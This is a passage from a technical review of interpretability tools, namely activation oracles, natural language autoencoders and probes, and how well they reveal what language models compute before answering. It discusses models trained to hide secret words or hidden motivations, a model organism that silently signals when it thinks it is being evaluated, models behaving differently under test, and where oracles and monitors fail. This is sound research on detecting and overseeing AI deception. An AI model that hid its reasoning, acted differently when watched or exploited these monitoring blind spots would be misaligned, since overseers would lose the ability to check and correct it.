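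*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used logits in a similar way to test whether the target model believed it was in evaluation or in deployment. The researchers named the two options in both orders, recorded the difference between their logits each time, and averaged the results. For the triangle problem, suppose (with invented numbers) that the logit of 48 minus the logit of 24 is +1.5 when the question mentions 48 first and −0.5 when it mentions 24 first. The average is +0.5, so the oracle slightly favours 48. The remaining difference of 1.0 in each case comes from a preference for whichever number is mentioned first. The investigator should also ask about a similar problem with a different answer, because an oracle that favours 48 there too may be biased towards that number regardless of the problem.

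Sampling several replies helps filter out guesses. On a secret-word test, Bauer and colleagues' oracle was right 46.6% of the time. When they drew ten replies and kept an answer only if at least eight agreed, they kept answers for 19.4% of the items, and 94.3% of those were right. The filter discarded more correct answers than it kept. All ten replies describe the same activation, so getting 48 in seven of them doesn't imply that the target would answer 48 in 70% of runs.

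### Natural language autoencoders

Oracle training needs questions with known answers, and researchers rarely know what a model was computing at a given token. In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, proposed a way to train without such answers. A natural language autoencoder has two parts, both of which start as copies of the target model. The verbaliser $V$ receives an activation $h$ and writes a description $z$. The reconstructor $R$ sees only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. They train together to reduce the error:

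$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|h - R(z)\big\|^2, \qquad z \sim V(h)$$

The reconstructor runs the description through the target's layers up to the one that produced $h$, then applies a learned linear map to the last activation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) compares the method to a sparse autoencoder in which ordinary English replaces the learned features. The method doesn't need a question, so the description can't take its content from one.

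At first, the verbaliser writes nonsense when it receives an activation in place of a word, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both parts on summaries of the text before each activation. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote these summaries after being told to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. The later descriptions keep the summaries' style and may have picked up some of their biases.

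The researchers measure reconstruction by the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{L}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. Always predicting that average gives a score of 0, and a perfect reconstruction gives 1. If activations differ from the average by a squared distance of 0.50 and the reconstruction error is 0.15, the score is 0.70. The initial training on summaries reached about 0.3 to 0.4, and the joint training raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

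For Gemma 3 27B, the joint training took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, or 576 chip-hours. Each activation's description takes roughly 500 tokens, so describing a transcript of 10,000 tokens would take about five million. An investigator looking for an early decision only needs descriptions for the prompt, which may have a few hundred tokens. They may also not have to train a new autoencoder for each version of a model. According to *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an autoencoder trained on the original model loses little accuracy on lightly fine-tuned versions.

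Fraser-Taliente and colleagues list the triangle problem among their cases, so the free-text reading of it in the system card probably came from a verbaliser of this kind rather than from an oracle answering a question.

The descriptions have helped in at least one audit. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test in which an automated investigator had to find the hidden motivation of a deliberately misaligned model without access to the model's training data. The investigator succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the descriptions and in less than 3% without them.

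### Good reconstruction and false sentences

A description can lead to an accurate reconstruction even if some of its sentences are false. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their method to the couplet about the carrot, the description included a line about "Wearing my white jacket", which is not in the prompt. False claims about the text were common, and their rate stayed roughly constant during training.

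To see why training didn't remove false claims, the researchers deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting a true claim usually did more harm than deleting a false one, so training does favour true claims to some extent. But deleting a false claim about a related subject did more harm than deleting an unrelated false claim. For example, a description of a text on Korean history named a historical source that the text did not mention, but the name would still help the reconstructor identify the text's subject.

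The score also covers the whole activation, which at the end of a geometry problem may reflect the topic, style, language and likely next word. A preference for 48 over 24 could be a very small part of the activation, so a description that got this preference wrong might score almost as well as one that got it right.

Chalnev, who developed a similar method independently, found that a description could pick out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that Chalnev took this mostly as a sign that the round trip from activation to text and back worked, not that the descriptions were good. A description can identify an activation without explaining it, just as a library's shelf mark identifies a book without describing it. Simple probes classified the same activations better than Chalnev's method did.

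More training can make the descriptions less useful. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, had Qwen3-8B answer mathematics problems immediately, with no written reasoning, and applied an autoencoder to the last token before the answer. They checked whether the description mentioned a plausible technique, such as Vieta's formula. The share of descriptions that did so rose during the first 100 rounds of training and then fell, although reconstruction kept improving. They suggest that the training may have replaced this information with details that were more useful for reconstruction. This is worrying for anyone looking for early decisions, because the test concerns computation that a model does before it writes anything.

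Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the two parts had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French reduced the reconstruction score only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. They also found that a claim is more likely to be true if it appears in the descriptions of several nearby tokens. They advise reading for recurring themes and confirming anything important with another method.

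### Editing a planned rhyme

The carrot couplet shows how such a confirmation can work. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for "rabbit" were active at the end of the first line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave the same couplet to Claude Opus 4.6, and the description at that newline mentioned a coming rhyme on "rabbit", along with several invented lines of verse.

They then edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the researchers steered the model with the difference between them:

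$$\Delta = R(z_{\text{edited}}) - R(z), \qquad h \to h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

They changed only the activation at the newline. When the strength $\alpha$ was at least 0.5, the model stopped using "rabbit", and the most common endings were "mouse" and "house". But they say the steering worked only about half the time, and some lines made little sense, such as one that ended with "a mouse in a house of a cat".

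The experiment shows that a change at the newline can alter the rhyme. It is weaker evidence that the model had planned to write "rabbit", because a vector made from text about a mouse might promote the word "mouse" whether or not the model had a plan. When the researchers replaced the whole newline activation with one reconstructed from the edited text, Claude Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme. The same replacement reliably produced "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku at the layer where earlier work had located the plan, so the Opus autoencoder may have been applied to the wrong layer.

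Another experiment avoided the problem raised by the word "mouse". Claude Opus 4.6 had a system prompt that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. The model nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one system prompt token and steered the model with the resulting vector. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector. The edit introduced no number for the model to repeat, so the description had apparently captured something that influenced the choice. However, the behaviour itself was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

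The method has also helped identify an answer that a model computed early. When a rigged tool returned 492 and Claude Opus 4.6 reported 491, the descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool. An attribution graph supported this by showing that features for a number ending in 91 were active on the original problem. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the mismatch at that point and had not planned to deceive the user.

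### Training a model to predict experiments on itself

Li and colleagues got correct answers from another source, by running experiments on a target model, and trained an explainer to predict the results. The explainer predicted which inputs activate a given feature and whether the target's answer would change if part of the prompt, such as a hint, were removed. It also predicted how activation patching would change the output, for instance when an activation from "Rome is the capital of" is inserted into the model's processing of a sentence about Paris.

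The questions about replaced activations resemble the test for whether a model uses an early activation, and an investigator can check the explainer's predictions by running the experiment. An explainer like this could help the investigator decide which of thousands of activations to test first.

Li and colleagues also compared explainers made from different models, with Llama 3.1 8B as the target. The table shows how well each explainer described features it had not seen in training, and how well it described whole activations. The two columns use different measures, each with a maximum of 100.

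| Explainer | Features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the target itself) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B (a close relative) | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, after aligning its activations with the target's | 74.1 | 33.8 |

The largest model was the worst at explaining the target's activations until the researchers trained a map between its activations and the target's. A model closely related to the target did as well as the target itself. The advantage therefore seems to come from having similar activations, and a more capable model does not automatically explain them better. This supports the usual practice of building an oracle from its target, even though doing so makes it harder to rule out that an explanation is the oracle's own guess.

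### Later training recipes

Bauer and colleagues tried to make oracles less vague and less likely to invent details. Their most effective change was a new set of questions, which a language model wrote by splitting a piece of the target's reasoning in two and asking about the second part. Each question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the first part's activations. These questions are much closer to the problem of early decisions than the original ones about system prompts, because the oracle has to anticipate what the target will write.

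Bauer and colleagues also trained the oracle to predict text that the target had written, gave it activations from five neighbouring layers, and doubled the strength of the added vector. On their own benchmark, where 0 means chance, the score rose from 0.244 to 0.435. The new questions alone raised it to 0.310. The score for avoiding vagueness rose from 0.076 to 0.205, which is still low. They describe the improved oracle as marginally more capable and substantially easier to use.

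*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) used a recipe from Choi and colleagues with Qwen3.6-27B. The recipe feeds activations from every layer of the target model into the matching layer of the oracle. In a fifth of the training examples, the oracle learns to predict responses that the target gives without reasoning, and in another 5% it learns to predict the next step in the target's reasoning.

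Bazzani and Mossing made similar changes to natural language autoencoders. Their verbaliser receives activations from 28 layers and a weighted summary of earlier tokens. For the last 50 rounds of training, they also rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones, which made the descriptions substantially more accurate. When they applied the reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague instead.

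These changes improved results on most of their tests, but not on the one most relevant to early decisions. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. When the model got the last question wrong, they removed the mark to find out whether it had caused the error. A judge then had to work this out from the autoencoder's description alone. Results on this test stopped improving after the first 100 rounds of training, and none of the new methods helped. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done with a different prompt. In that case, a better explainer would not help, and an investigator would have to remove the mark and run the model again.

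## Tests of whether an oracle's explanation can be trusted

Suppose an activation oracle receives an activation from the end of a prompt and names the answer that the target model goes on to give. The oracle may have read an answer that the target model had already computed. But it may also have recovered the question from the activation (text inversion) and solved it itself, or picked up a cue, such as a person's name, and added a fact from its own weights that the target model may not have.

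To test for text inversion, an investigator can give a language model the prompt as ordinary text and see whether that model does as well as the oracle. To test for the oracle's own knowledge, they need a case where the oracle and the target model have learned different things.

### Answers that the text gives away

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) applies the text-only control to a test that earlier researchers had used to show that such methods work. The target model reads a text that mentions, say, the United States, and a second model has to name the country's currency from the target's activations. A version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on LatentQA data averaged 64% over six kinds of question when it read the activations. The same model without that training also averaged 64% when it read only the text and the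 question. With Ministral 8B, another small open model, reading the text worked better than reading the activations (68% against 61%).

Li and colleagues then tested whether activations contain enough information to reconstruct the input text. They trained a model on 8.8 million passages to do this, and gave its reconstructions to an ordinary language model along with the question. On questions about currencies, this two-step method scored 82%, compared with 79% for the model that read the activations directly. On questions about which sport an athlete plays, it scored 76%, compared with 84%. A high score on this test is therefore not evidence that an oracle extracts anything beyond the input text, although the results don't prove that oracles work by reconstructing it.

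### PersonaQA

Li and colleagues tested whether the answers draw on the target model's knowledge or on that of the model reading its activations. They invented a set of people and fine-tuned target models on their biographies. The dataset, PersonaQA, gives each person a country and a favourite food, drink, sport, kind of music and board game. The model reading the activations was not trained on the biographies.

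In the first version, each person's attributes fit the associations of their name. The trained reader named the right country 72% of the time, but a model could guess many of these countries from the names. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, the reader's accuracy fell to 3%, close to the 2% for a model that saw only the text. Its answers about the shuffled people matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones, so it was apparently guessing from the names. On a third version, with invented people and invented attributes, it scored zero on all six questions.

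The experiment most relevant to the triangle problem reversed the roles, so that the reader had learned the invented biographies and the target model had not. A faithful reader should have found nothing, but this one named the favourite food from its own training 45% of the time and the country 12% of the time. Some of these answers may be lucky guesses, because the researchers had used no more than ten values per attribute when training such a reader, but luck is unlikely to explain the 45%. An oracle can evidently recite a fact it has memorised while describing a model that never learned it.

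Karvonen and colleagues repeated the shuffled test with their activation oracles. The original data were not public, so they built their own set of 100 people, with 500 synthetic biographies and interviews for each. The target model read only "My name is" and a name. On the open models, accuracy was about 5% for an untrained oracle and about 14% for one trained on the full range of tasks. The oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%, but training on a wider range of tasks made no clear difference for that model.

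Neither the prompt nor the oracle's weights contained these facts, so the gain over guessing must come from the activations. This is the best evidence that an oracle can do more than reconstruct the input text. But the oracles for open models were right only 14% of the time.

The poor results may be partly due to the target models. They answered open questions about the people correctly more than 80% of the time, but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that the activations may not hold the facts robustly. In related data from Li and colleagues, even probes reached only about 25%.

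### The same words in a different situation

In 2026, a group of safety researchers tested the released oracles for Qwen3 models, mainly the 32-billion-parameter one, on tasks where nearby text would be little help. In one task, the target model received either a complete problem, such as one about a swimming pool 25 m long and 10 m wide, or a version that gave the pool's area but not its dimensions. The researchers collected 54 neutral phrases, like "That means we only need to", that occurred in the reasoning for both versions. Because the wording was identical, the oracle could identify the version only from a difference in the target model's state.

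The oracle gave the same verdict for the complete and incomplete versions of the problem in 53 of the 54 cases. It never identified what was missing, and it reported missing information 59% of the time when the problem was complete. The target model's activations at those tokens may not have encoded the gap, which would explain why the oracle missed it but not why it reported gaps in complete problems.

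The researchers also asked the oracle why the target model was about to backtrack at about 2,300 points in its reasoning. They chose points where the preceding text didn't make the reason obvious. About 10% of the oracle's answers were correct and specific. After the researchers removed cases that a language model could answer from the preceding text, about 5% remained.

They then edited the earlier reasoning in 15 transcripts so that the model would backtrack for a different reason, without changing the tokens whose activations the oracle received. In one example, the model was checking that $17 \times 23 = 391$, using an algebraic identity in the original transcript and the last digit in the edited one. The oracle updated its answer correctly, but the words "units digit" appeared just before the tokens it was reading. Every correct update in this experiment repeated a keyword from that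 position.

A simpler test, closer to the triangle problem, used arithmetic problems that the target model had to answer with no written reasoning. The oracle had to name each answer just before the model wrote it. It suggested "10" and "12" for every problem, whether the true answer was 138 or −8,369. The researchers did not check whether the correct number was high on the oracle's list of alternatives. Still, an oracle that suggests the same numbers every time will sometimes be right by accident, and an investigator who sees only one reading can't tell when that has happened.

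Tests on censored topics showed how much an oracle can add to what it reads from activations. Qwen3 models deny or refuse to discuss facts they know about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The oracle always distinguished sensitive prompts from harmless ones, but an ordinary copy of Qwen that read the conversation as text described the withheld facts roughly as well as the oracle did, and sometimes in more detail. The oracle also sometimes revealed more without activations than with them. Its training had apparently weakened the model's habit of withholding these facts, which were already in the oracle's weights.

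The oracles did better on some tasks. When the researchers steered the target model slightly toward talking like a pirate, its text hardly changed. The oracle detected the steering, but a language model that read the text did not. Text inversion can't explain that result, but researchers include pirate instructions in the examples they use to train oracles, so the task was familiar. In another test, the oracle was given four options for why a model was changing course. It chose correctly 66% of the time, compared with 47% for a language model that saw only the same few tokens, but the test had only 15 questions, so the gap was about three questions.

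The oracle's answers were also often too vague to be proved wrong. A grader judged 49.4% of its answers on one set of reasoning transcripts to be vague or generic. The researchers recommended asking constrained questions, such as multiple choice, or comparing logits. They listed the lack of calibration training among the causes that developers could fix.

### How sure the oracle is

An oracle's answer doesn't show how reliable it is. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compares five ways to estimate that reliability. A confidence score is well calibrated if it matches the rate of correct answers, so that answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

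The tests used models that hide a secret word. Each method had 6,000 samples per oracle, one for each combination of 20 words, 100 prompts for the target model and three questions for the oracle. The four oracles, which came from Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 27 billion parameters, were right between 17% and 65% of the time.

| Method | What the investigator does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Scores all 20 candidate words with the oracle's probabilities | Most accurate, and best at separating right answers from wrong ones |
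| Agreement | Draws 20 answers and takes the share of the most common one | Best calibrated when the answer is free text |
| Answer probability | Multiplies the probabilities of the answer's tokens | Similar to agreement after rescaling on labelled examples |
| Fixed labels | Scores five labels from "very low" to "very high" | Some useful signal |
| Stated number | Asks the oracle for its confidence from 0 to 100 | No useful signal |

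An oracle's stated confidence can be badly misleading. For a model that was hiding the word "blue", the oracle's stated confidence was 100% for both a correct answer and an incorrect one. Measuring confidence by agreement among 20 samples gave 75% for the correct answer and 10% for the incorrect one.

Forced choice more than doubled the accuracy of one oracle. Torrielli and colleagues attribute the gain to generic words such as "secret", which take probability from the real answer when the oracle can write anything. The method computes

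$$c(a) = \frac{P(a)}{\sum_{b \in C} P(b)}$$

where $C$ is the list of candidates and $P(a)$ is the probability the oracle gives to answer $a$.

In the triangle problem, the forced-choice percentage depends on which candidate answers the investigator lists. Suppose (with invented numbers) that an oracle assigns a probability of 0.06 to 48, 0.02 to 24, and the remaining 0.92 to vague phrases. If 48 and 24 are the only candidates, 48 scores 0.06/0.08, or 75%. That figure only compares the two listed answers, so it isn't the probability that the target model internally represented 48. Adding other plausible areas, such as 36 and 96, would make the test fairer.

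Calibration on secret words may not carry over to memorised answers either, because each target model hides the same word in every conversation, whereas a memorised answer concerns one problem. Torrielli and colleagues needed only five labelled words to tune the sampling temperature for the agreement method. A few problems with known memorised answers might therefore be enough to recalibrate the method, but nobody has shown this.

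The choice of layer can matter more than the choice of method. The oracle for Qwen3.6-27B named the secret word 41% of the time from activations at 75% of the model's depth, but only 6% of the time from activations at 50%.

### Concepts an oracle learns to ignore

In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that an oracle trained on the model under investigation was not the best at reading that model's activations. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", and trained an oracle on activations from each copy.

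The effect was clearest for models trained only on the word game, which gave hints without naming the word. An oracle trained on the original Qwen model recovered the exact word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a model that hid a different word and 35% for oracles trained on a model that hid the same word. The gap was almost as large when a grader also accepted closely related words (99%, 86% and 51%), so near misses don't account for it.

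Even when the oracle gave some other answer, a probe could still find the hidden word in the oracle's own activations. Further tests showed that the oracle's middle and later layers suppressed the word. A plausible explanation is that the word was present in nearly all the activations the oracle saw in training but was rarely the right thing to write, so the oracle learned to treat it as background.

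All the oracles did worse, and differed less from each other, when the target models had learned to refuse questions about the word. The experiment also covers only one small model and five words. If the explanation above is right, the blind spot is a bigger danger for traits that affect everything a model does, such as a hidden goal, than for a memorised 48 that is active on a single problem. Either way, Bersia and Gaintseva give a good reason not to treat an oracle's failure to mention something as strong evidence that it is absent.

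### Fifty chances to find evaluation awareness

Developers want to know whether a model recognises that it is being tested, since it may behave better in a test than in ordinary use, but they cannot tell from its text alone. When the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Opus 4.6 after an interaction whether it had been in an evaluation, the model identified evaluations 45.5% of the time, up from 12.5% for Claude Opus 4.5. It mentioned being tested without prompting in 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, which cites these figures, points out that a fall in such remarks could mean either that the model recognises tests less often or that it more often recognises them without saying so.

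An oracle might detect what a model recognised but left unsaid, but nobody has a record of what the model recognised to check the oracle against. The study's researchers therefore trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its response whenever it believed it was being evaluated, and not to discuss this in its reasoning. They trained it mainly on about 164,000 synthetic documents about a fictional family of models that behaves this way. When they told the model that it belonged to this family, § appeared in 99.7% of its responses to MMLU, a set of exam questions, and in 14.8% of its responses to recorded user requests. On a set of harmful requests, the rate rose from 5.0% to 94.3% when they also stated in the system prompt that the interaction was an evaluation.

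The researchers then gave oracles activations from before the symbol and asked them whether the model believed it was in evaluation or in deployment. The oracles could not consistently predict the symbol better than chance. Neither could ten probes or 22 measures based on a method that translates activations into likely words.

This is discouraging, but the symbol is an imperfect label. It appeared in 0.2% of responses to scenarios about AI agents that turn against their employers, although the original model had written about being tested in 13.5% of its reasoning there. The symbol seems to depend heavily on whether a prompt looks like an exam question, so an oracle that detected a more general suspicion of being tested would score poorly.

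Anthropic used its free-text oracle for a similar purpose in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6. It sampled 50 tokens from each transcript, generated an explanation for each, and counted the transcript as evaluation-aware if any of the 50 explanations indicated awareness. This rule is sensitive to rare mistakes. Assume that the oracle wrongly reports awareness at 2% of tokens and that the mistakes are independent. The share of unaware transcripts that the rule would flag is then

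$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^{50} \approx 0.64$$

The 2% error rate per token is an assumption. A fairly accurate oracle could still flag most of the transcripts it should not flag. Keeping the share flagged wrongly below 5% would require an error rate of about 0.1% per token.

Such errors would also make real differences look smaller. If the oracle caught every aware transcript, doubling the true share of aware transcripts from 20% to 40% would raise the measured rate only from 71% to 78%.

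Requiring at least four of the 50 explanations to agree would lower the false flag rate to about 2%, again if the mistakes are independent. They probably aren't, because tokens in one transcript share a topic and a style that may mislead the oracle repeatedly. If the mistakes are correlated, the any-token rule will produce fewer false flags than calculated, but the four-token rule will produce more. To measure the actual rates, researchers can apply the whole procedure to ordinary conversations that weren't designed as tests and report how many it flags.

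Fraser-Taliente and colleagues offer a partial check of this kind. Their natural language autoencoders reported that the target model was aware of being tested more often on evaluations than on real user traffic, and less often after the researchers made the evaluations more realistic. A constant false-alarm rate would not produce this pattern, but text inversion could. A verbaliser that recovers an artificial-looking scenario from the activation may infer that the scenario is a test, whether or not the target model did.

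### Do the explanations help predict behaviour?

A useful explanation should help someone predict what the model would do if the prompt were different. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested three interpretability tools by this standard, using a system called CHIVE. CHIVE runs a target model 30 times on each prompt, looks for unexpected behaviour, then edits the prompt and runs the model again to see which edits make a difference.

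A user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a script containing a function called `randomNum`, with parameters named "max" and "min". In 26 of 30 runs, the model wrote that `randomNum(10, 2)` returns numbers from 2 to 9, when it returns numbers from 2 to 11. After CHIVE renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the model made this mistake in 1 of 30 runs.

In the main test, Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and one proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would substantially change the behaviour. The researchers then let it consult one of the tools up to five times. They counted an edit as effective if it changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if the change was 15 points or less. They repeated the test with two other predictors. The table gives the AUC for 1,294 proposed edits to prompts for Gemma 3 27B.

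| What the predictor had | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The result was the same with Qwen3-8B as the target model and with more tool calls.

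The predictors did use the tools' output. In one case, Gemma wrongly explained a piece of code as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation. The natural language autoencoder's descriptions repeatedly mentioned that phrase but not the surrounding code, and the predictor correctly concluded that Gemma would make the same mistake without that code. In another case, Gemma called a tool with the channel name "xqc", which it had copied from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The descriptions referred to famous streamers, a reasonable guess since xqc is one, but this led the predictor to the wrong answer.

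The natural language autoencoder made Claude Opus 4.8 more likely to predict that an edit would have no effect. Its accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on ineffective edits but fell from 73% to 63% on effective ones, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but both were already visible in the transcript. In a sample of 479 effective edits, a grader found an explicit causal link between the two in the descriptions for only three (0.6%). Vaguer hints of a link appeared for 47% of the effective edits, but also for 30% of the ineffective ones.

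Karvonen and colleagues also considered a more modest use for these tools: suggesting explanations for an investigator to test. They described answer thrashing to two older Claude models without mentioning its cause, and asked for the five most likely explanations. Claude Opus 4.1 put a memorised wrong label first in all ten attempts. Claude Opus 4.5 put it first in six and among its top three in all ten. So investigators didn't need an oracle to think of this explanation for the 48. The oracle's reading is valuable only if it helps confirm the explanation, which is much closer to the task the tools failed.

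The comparison has limits. Most of the behaviours were simple mistakes or odd choices, and an oracle may do better on more elaborate behaviour with a clearer internal representation. The predictors could not edit the prompt or steer the model, since that would have meant running the experiment they were supposed to predict. The secret words in the earlier successes were easier to spot because the concept was active in the model but absent from the prompt. The same would be true of a memorised 48 if the number is not in the problem.

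Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on these tools "should only be treated as suggestive evidence". They observe that most case studies in system cards don't compare the tool's explanation with what someone could infer from the transcript alone, and recommend that authors separate the two. They also suggest training the tools on CHIVE's data, or looking for causes in the model's weights and circuits if the activations don't contain them.

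In a related kind of training, the target models learned to predict how edits would change their own behaviour. Qwen3-8B improved substantially, but Llama 3.1 8B predicted Qwen's behaviour just as well after training on the same examples, so there was no sign that Qwen had used special access to its own internal state.

### Controls for the reading of 48

For the triangle problem, Anthropic's oracle wrote that "the standard answer is 48". The main worry is that the oracle, made from an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, recalled the 48 from its own training, much as the reader in the reversed PersonaQA experiment recited favourite foods. Anthropic does not say whether that early version had already trained on the problem with the wrong label. Ordinary text inversion is less of a worry, because an oracle that had recovered the problem and solved it correctly would have written 24.

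For the quickest check, Anthropic could give the early version the problem as plain text, without activations, and ask for an immediate answer. If the answer is 48, the oracle probably had the same answer in its weights. If it isn't, the oracle is less likely to have recalled the answer, but it still could have, since training an oracle can bring out knowledge that doesn't show up in the original model's answers.

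A fuller set of controls changes the activation and the oracle separately. The table shows how many of 100 explanations might name 48 as the answer under three accounts of where that answer came from. All the numbers are invented.

| Test | Target model recalled 48 | Oracle recalled 48 | Oracle tends to guess 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original activation and oracle | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Original oracle, no activation | 2 | 2 | 60 |
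| Original oracle, activations from other geometry problems | 2 | 2 | 60 |
| Original oracle, activation from a checkpoint never trained on the wrong label | 2 | 60 | 60 |
| Original activation, oracle whose weights never saw the problem | 60 | 2 | Depends on the new oracle |

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model from some point in its training. The fourth test keeps the same problem but uses a target model that had no chance to memorise the wrong answer. If the oracle still writes 48, the number can't have come from the target model's memory of the label. The fifth test keeps the original target model but uses an oracle that had no chance to memorise the answer. Real results could fall between the columns, because both models may have learned the answer.

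The two checkpoints should differ as little as possible apart from the wrong label. Retraining a large model without one problem would be far too expensive, but a developer may have saved a checkpoint shortly before the problem first appeared in training. An oracle built from that checkpoint should still be able to interpret the later model's activations, as an explainer made from Llama 3 could with Llama 3.1. The developer should confirm this on other activations first. Otherwise, a failure to find 48 might only mean that the new oracle interprets the later model's activations badly.

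Besides fixing the token and layer in advance, the investigator should collect many explanations for each test and shuffle them all before grading, so that the grader doesn't know which test an explanation came from. The grader should record which number, if any, the explanation gives as the answer, and shouldn't count a 48 that appears as the length of a side.

The grader should also ignore how convincing the explanation sounds. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B that was first trained on deliberately implausible guesses about what the model was thinking. After full training, it reconstructed activations nearly as well as one first trained on plausible guesses, yet 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Phrases such as "classic geometry problem" may therefore come as much from an explainer's first training examples as from the activation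 it is describing.

Even 100 explanations per test would all concern one problem. Anthropic could run the same tests on, say, 40 problems with wrong labels. Suppose the oracle named the wrong label for 24 of them when given activations from the trained model, but for only three when given activations from before the model was trained on those problems. That would be much stronger evidence than a single quotation. Mislabelled problems are especially useful here because the memorised and correct answers are different numbers, so an oracle that merely solves the problem will usually give the correct answer instead of the memorised one.

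## Probes and steering: predicting and changing an answer from activations

An activation oracle produces text, and someone has to judge whether it is true. A probe returns a number, so researchers can test it on hundreds of questions and report how often it is right. However, each probe predicts only one thing, such as whether the model's final answer will be "yes" or "no".

### A probe made from two averages

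Cox and colleagues, whose results on spotting anachronisms came up at the start, used one of the simplest probes available. They ran a model on a set of training questions, recorded the activation at the last token before the reasoning, and sorted these activations by the answer the model eventually gave. The probe is the difference between the two averages:

$$w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$$

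To score a new question, they measured how closely its activation $x$ points in the direction of $w$:

$$s = \cos(x, w) = \frac{x \cdot w}{\|x\|\,\|w\|}$$

Suppose activations had only two entries and averaged $(3, 2)$ before a "yes" and $(1, 3)$ before a "no". Then $w = (3, 2) - (1, 3) = (2, -1)$. A new activation of $(3, 1)$ scores $5/\sqrt{50} \approx 0.71$, while $(1, 3)$ scores $-1/\sqrt{50} \approx -0.14$. The probe therefore ranks the question behind $(3, 1)$ as more likely to get a "yes".

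The AUC measures how good such a ranking is. Here the positive cases are the questions the model answered "yes", and a tie counts as half:

$$\text{AUC} = \Pr(s_{\text{yes}} > s_{\text{no}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s_{\text{yes}} = s_{\text{no}})$$

If two "yes" questions score 0.71 and 0.32, and two "no" questions score 0.60 and −0.14, the "yes" question scores higher in three of the four yes/no pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. A probe that always predicts the more common answer can have high accuracy, but not a high AUC. In the data behind *Why2Speak*, staying silent is the right choice about 87% of the time, so always predicting silence would give about 87% accuracy but an AUC of 0.5.

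A difference-of-means probe has little capacity to compute an answer itself, because it can only use a direction in which the two groups of activations differ on average. Steering with the same vector $w$ tests whether the direction that predicts an answer can also change it.

### Yes or no, before the reasoning

Cox and colleagues tested two Gemma 2 models and three Qwen 2.5 models on four tasks. The models had to decide whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a statement follows from a few facts about an ordering, whether a social action is acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport is plausible. Each task had 500 training and 500 test questions. The prompt included four worked examples with reasoning and ended with "Let's think step by step:". The probe read the activation at that final colon.

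The answer options were labelled A and B in random order. The researchers sorted the activations by the meaning of the answer, so a probe that only predicted the letter would have failed. The table gives the AUC on the test questions.

| Model | Anachronisms | Social | Sports | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.924 | 0.688 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.956 | 0.878 |
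| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.988 | 0.993 | 0.808 | 0.707 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.996 | 0.998 | 0.903 | 0.690 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.961 | 0.778 |

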